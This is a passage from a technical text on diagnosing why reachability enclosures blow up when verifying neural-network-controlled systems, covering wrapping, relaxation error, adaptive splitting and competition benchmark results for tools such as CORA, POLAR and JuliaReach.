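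The three rates for the running example are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.57. The failed run's rate of 1.46 is too high for wrapping alone to explain, so something else is adding width. It is also well below 2.57, so the verifier has kept at least part of the link.

These products describe boxes. For a verifier with fixed axes $B$, the relevant matrix is $|B^{-1}MB|$. For one that uses zonotopes, the gap between the first two rates shows only how much frequent order reduction could loosen the enclosure. The derivatives also come from a single trajectory, so they may miss regions where the controller saturates.

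### Set the relaxation error to zero

For the third test, the engineer edits the verifier to keep the network's slope but set the error interval around it to zero. The result is unsound, so it is useful only for diagnosis. If the growth hardly changes, the cause is in the plant analysis, the set representation or a lost link. In the running example, the growth rate falls from 1.46 to 1.00, so relaxation error contributes to the growth.

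The test works only if the relaxation uses the network's real slope. Some relaxations bound this controller by $-0.5s \pm 0.5R$, and deleting the error term leaves a controller half as strong as the real one. Even with exact sets, the test would give a rate of 0.79 instead of 0.5. The test also misses dependency loss, because a verifier that passes on only the control's range may have no relaxation error to delete.

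### How the causes feed each other

It would be wrong to conclude that relaxation error alone sank the run. The table gives the growth per step for all four combinations.

| State set | With relaxation error | Without |
|---|---|---|
| New box at every step | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| All generators kept | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Wrapping from the boxes and relaxation error from the network together make the enclosure grow exponentially, but neither does so alone. An engineer who removed only one of them would see the exponential growth stop and blame that one. Looking for a single cause is therefore slightly misguided here.

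Wrapping and relaxation error interact because wrapping can make more ReLU units uncertain. If wrapping widens a unit's input range from $[0.2, 1]$, where the relaxation is exact, to $[-0.2, 1.4]$, the unit contributes an error of about 0.09. This error widens the next state set and can make further units uncertain.

In a smooth network the relaxation error grows roughly with the square of the width, which suggests a simple model for the radius:

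$$r_{k+1} = a\,r_k + b\,r_k^2.$$

Here $a$ includes the wrapping and $b$ the relaxation error. The set shrinks if its initial radius $r_0$ is below $(1-a)/b$ and grows if it is above. With $b = 1$, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. Above the threshold, the growth accelerates. With $a = 0.9$, a radius of 1 grows to 1.9, then 5.3, then 33. A growth factor that rises from step to step is therefore a good sign of this feedback. The feedback also explains why a slightly smaller initial set sometimes allows a proof where the larger one fails.

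### Raise the order or lengthen the queue

The remaining tests change the verifier's settings or the problem. Raising the zonotope order or lengthening the queue of symbolic remainders makes the verifier box its old errors less often. If the enclosure tightens by a factor that increases with time, wrapping from order reduction or from emptying the queue was causing the growth. This test would suit DiffReach's unstable long runs, because DiffReach keeps only a short record of past remainders.

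Wrapping may still be the cause after a negative result, because the verifier may box errors at a place the setting doesn't control, such as the network's output in POLAR. In CORA, a positive result can also come from reduced dependency loss, because order reduction removes factors shared by the state and control, and a higher order preserves more of them.

### Change the integration step

For a plant described by an ODE, the engineer can halve the solver's time step. If the sets become tighter, the solver's truncation error or the plant's curvature caused much of the excess width. If they become wider, as RINO's did on one benchmark, the solver is probably wrapping. If nothing changes, the excess most likely comes from the network, which runs equally often at either step size. However, the tightening and widening can also cancel near the best step size, so it is safer to try several sizes.

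The control step must stay the same, because changing it changes the loop itself. In the competition, for example, the toolbox immrax treats the network as acting continuously instead of holding its output between samples. The other three tools in 2026 proved the property on the single pendulum, but Sasaki and colleagues show an immrax simulation that violates it.

### Shrink the initial set

Halving the radius of the initial set can help identify the cause, because the sources of width scale differently with it. The excess width from wrapping halves, as does true expansion in a nearly linear loop. Errors from curvature fall to about a quarter, while the width added by disturbances, solver tolerances and fixed safety margins stays the same.

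Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a bound of this kind for interval methods. At time $t$, the distance from a true trajectory to the corners of the box is at most

$$e^{ct}\,d_0 + \frac{\ell\,(e^{ct}-1)}{c}\,\eta$$

plus a similar term for disturbances. Here $d_0$ is the initial distance, $\eta$ is the largest gap between the network and its bounds, and $\ell$ measures how strongly the control affects the plant. (The theorem assumes that the network acts continuously.) A smaller initial set reduces the first term at once, but reduces the second only if the verifier recomputes the network's bounds on the smaller set.

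The rate $c$ comes from the differential equation for the box's corners, so it includes both true expansion and growth from wrapping. For a plain rotation, $c$ is 1 even though the true set doesn't expand.

The scaling test can fail to distinguish relaxation error from wrapping in ReLU networks. In the running example, the units switch at $s = 0$, in the middle of every set, so the relaxation error is proportional to the width and halves just as wrapping does. Moving the initial set to one side of $s = 0$ removes the relaxation error until the trajectories cross $s = 0$.

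### A run in which the network was mostly to blame

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, traced a POLAR run that blew up within four steps. The plant is

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - x_1^3, \qquad \dot x_2 = u,$$

and both variables start in $[0.7, 0.9]$. They compared the enclosures with 1,000 simulated samples and recorded the remainders at the two steps where the sets became much too large.

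| Remainder | Step 3 | Step 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ±0.98 | ±4.47 | 4.6 times |
| Plant | ±0.17 | ±0.46 | 2.7 times |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the network's approximation causes most of the overestimation. The figures support this conclusion, since the network's remainder is larger and grows faster than the plant's remainder, and feeds directly into it through $\dot x_2 = u$. Wrapping in the plant analysis was therefore not the main cause.

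The network's remainder also includes error carried over from the state set. But if the state's remainder entering step 4 was about 0.17, the network's slopes would have to add up to about 26 for that error alone to produce a remainder of 4.47. The measurements cannot separate relaxation error from wrapping between the network's layers. A run with the relaxation error set to zero would have separated them.

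### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Typical test results | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| True expansion | Samples spread as fast as the enclosure | Smaller initial set or another controller |
| Wrapping | Re-boxing rate far above the true rate; higher order or longer queue helps | Better set representation, or bounds computed directly from the initial set |
| Dependency loss | Growth near the rate for separate control; zero relaxation error barely helps | Shared variables for state and control, or bounds computed directly from the initial set |
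| Relaxation error | Zero relaxation error slows growth sharply | Tighter network bounds, splitting with new network bounds, or retraining |
| Plant solver's error | Shorter time steps help | Shorter steps or a higher polynomial order |

Splitting appears only once in the table because it does not lower the growth rate of wrapping in a linear loop. It works much better on curvature and on relaxation error, which shrinks because smaller pieces have fewer uncertain units.

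### Splitting only where the boxes expand

Uniform splitting spends most of its effort on pieces that would have been fine anyway. The algorithm of Harapanahalli and colleagues splits a box only when it is about to become too wide:

```
for each control step and each current box:
    integrate the box over a small fraction of the step
    extrapolate its width to the end of the step
    if the width exceeds the limit and further splits are allowed:
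        return to the start of the step
        halve the box along every axis and repeat for each piece
    else:
        integrate to the end of the step
```

With $n$ state variables, each split creates $2^n$ pieces. The user sets one maximum depth for splitting and another for recomputing the network's bounds. Pieces deeper than the second limit reuse the bounds computed for a larger box that contains them, which saves time because the network analysis usually takes most of the running time.

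On the double integrator over five steps, the algorithm reached a final area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds. Everett and colleagues' method reached 0.010 in 3.1 seconds, and the paper's claim of a 33 per cent improvement in a quarter of the time is based on this comparison. But much of that gain comes from the underlying interval method. With uniform splitting, the same method reached 0.0090 in 1.5 seconds, so choosing where to split reduced the area by 17 per cent and the time by 43 per cent.

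The two depths also allow a sound version of the relaxation test. On a vehicle with four state variables, Harapanahalli and colleagues ran uniform splitting to the same depth twice, the second time with network bounds recomputed one level further down. The final volume fell from 1.99 to 0.80 and the time rose from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. Only the network's bounds had changed, so at least 60 per cent of the first volume was due to their looseness and its later effects. (In side length, this is about 20 per cent.)

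### Computing each bound directly from the initial set

Like the adaptive polytopes of Entesari and Fazlyab, DeepNNC avoids wrapping by never passing a set from one step to the next. Zhang, Ruan and Xu describe this tool in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*. It treats each state variable at a chosen time as a function $\varphi$ of the initial state and searches for the minimum and maximum of $\varphi$. It only needs to run the loop from selected points, so the type of network doesn't matter.

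The search relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is known at the ends of an interval $[a,b]$, it cannot fall below

$$\frac{\varphi(a)+\varphi(b)}{2} - L\,\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

For an interval of length 0.4 with end values of 1.0 and 0.6 and $L = 2$, this bound is 0.4. The algorithm splits the interval with the lowest bound at the point where that bound would be reached, evaluates $\varphi$ there, and stops when the lowest bound and the lowest value found are close enough. With several initial variables, it nests one search inside another, so the number of simulations can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

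DeepNNC's weak point is its estimate of $L$, which is the steepest slope between sampled points multiplied by a safety factor above 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method is sound at any iteration, but the proof requires an $L$ at least as large as the true one. The estimate is guaranteed to meet this requirement only in the limit of ever denser samples, because it can miss a narrow spike between two samples. By the standard of the other tools, the result is therefore a very good estimate rather than a proof.

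A guaranteed constant would itself grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the running example, multiplying the worst-case gains of the plant and controller gives a factor of 3.5 per step in the maximum norm, or about 276,000 over ten steps. The true constant after ten steps is below 0.003. With the guaranteed constant, the bounds would still converge, but only after a vast number of simulations.

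With estimated constants, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds on six small benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report that it was on average 37 times faster than Sherlock and 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0. The comparison favors DeepNNC because it covers only one chosen point in time. The other tools must compute all the earlier steps to reach that point, while DeepNNC needs new searches for every additional one.

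Its sets were also the tightest in the comparison. On one sigmoid benchmark the area was 7.8, compared with 21 for Verisig 2.0, but on another the difference was under 5 per cent. By the paper's own figures, the areas were between 1.8 and 26 times as large as those from an exhaustive search with 1,000 points, though the paper calls them slightly larger. Some of the excess area must be the empty space that any simple polygon leaves around a curved set.

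### Changing the network instead of the verifier

Tian and colleagues responded to their failed run by changing the controller. They inserted a layer at the network's input that divides the range of each state variable into equal intervals and passes on only the endpoints of the interval containing the current value. All states in one cell of the resulting grid receive the same control, so the verifier runs the network once per cell and needs no relaxation, whatever the network's size or activation functions. Their tool, BBReach, merges neighbouring cells to keep the number of sets manageable.

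This removes relaxation error by construction. The control is constant within each cell, so there is no dependency to lose there. Wrapping can return when the tool merges sets into larger boxes. The controller also becomes cruder. In the running example, a cell around the origin would receive one fixed control, so the loop could no longer settle at a point. Tian and colleagues report that their networks still earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks. The method cannot help with a controller that is already in service and cannot be changed.

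Milder retraining can also help a great deal. One of the competition's benchmarks, a robot that must avoid an obstacle, comes with two controllers of the same architecture. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other, robust controller was trained on whole sets of perturbed states instead of single points. With the same plant and initial set, CORA used recursive splitting and took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, but took 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. This comparison shows how much of the difficulty can lie in the network, but it does not isolate relaxation error, because the two controllers may also give the loop different matrices.

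### What still needs splitting or fails

The competition's recent results show more progress in speed than in what the tools can prove. Manzanas Lopez (2024) reported that returning tools had become up to ten times faster on some benchmarks. In 2026 the organisers reused the twelve benchmarks from 2025, and the verified, falsified and unknown cases stayed essentially the same. JuliaReach, for instance, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes but proved nothing new.

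Splitting is still common. Some tools need it for the quadrotor and the ReLU version of TORA, and the table lists three more cases from the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not verified | 67 s (225 pieces) | 825 s (72 pieces) |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 412 s (recursive splitting) | 135 s (640 pieces) | not verified |
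| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s (25 pieces) | 7.6 s |

NNV, which took part in 2025 but not in 2026, depended on splitting even more. According to Manzanas Lopez (2025), NNV needed 1,400 pieces for the single pendulum, which has two state variables. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the same system without any reported splitting. The report attributes NNV's failures on the remaining benchmarks to the conservativeness of its approach, but does not specify which kind of error caused them.

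In 2026, there were two benchmarks that no tool could verify on their full initial sets. One is the pole balanced on a cart, which has 500 control steps. The other is spacecraft docking, which JuliaReach could verify only after halving the range of initial velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target.

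That explanation doesn't fit CORA's result, because a safety condition plays no part in computing the reachable set. The set exploded over the 40 seconds while CORA's simulations stayed stable, so by the first test the growth is surplus. The plant is linear, so curvature in the plant isn't the cause either. The remaining candidates are wrapping, a weakened link between state and control, and the relaxation of a network with two layers of 256 tanh units over a starting region 36 metres wide in each direction. Jafarpour and colleagues had earlier reported using plain boxes to verify a docking problem from the competition, so the obstacle may well be specific to the tool. Setting the relaxation error to zero in CORA would be a sensible next experiment.
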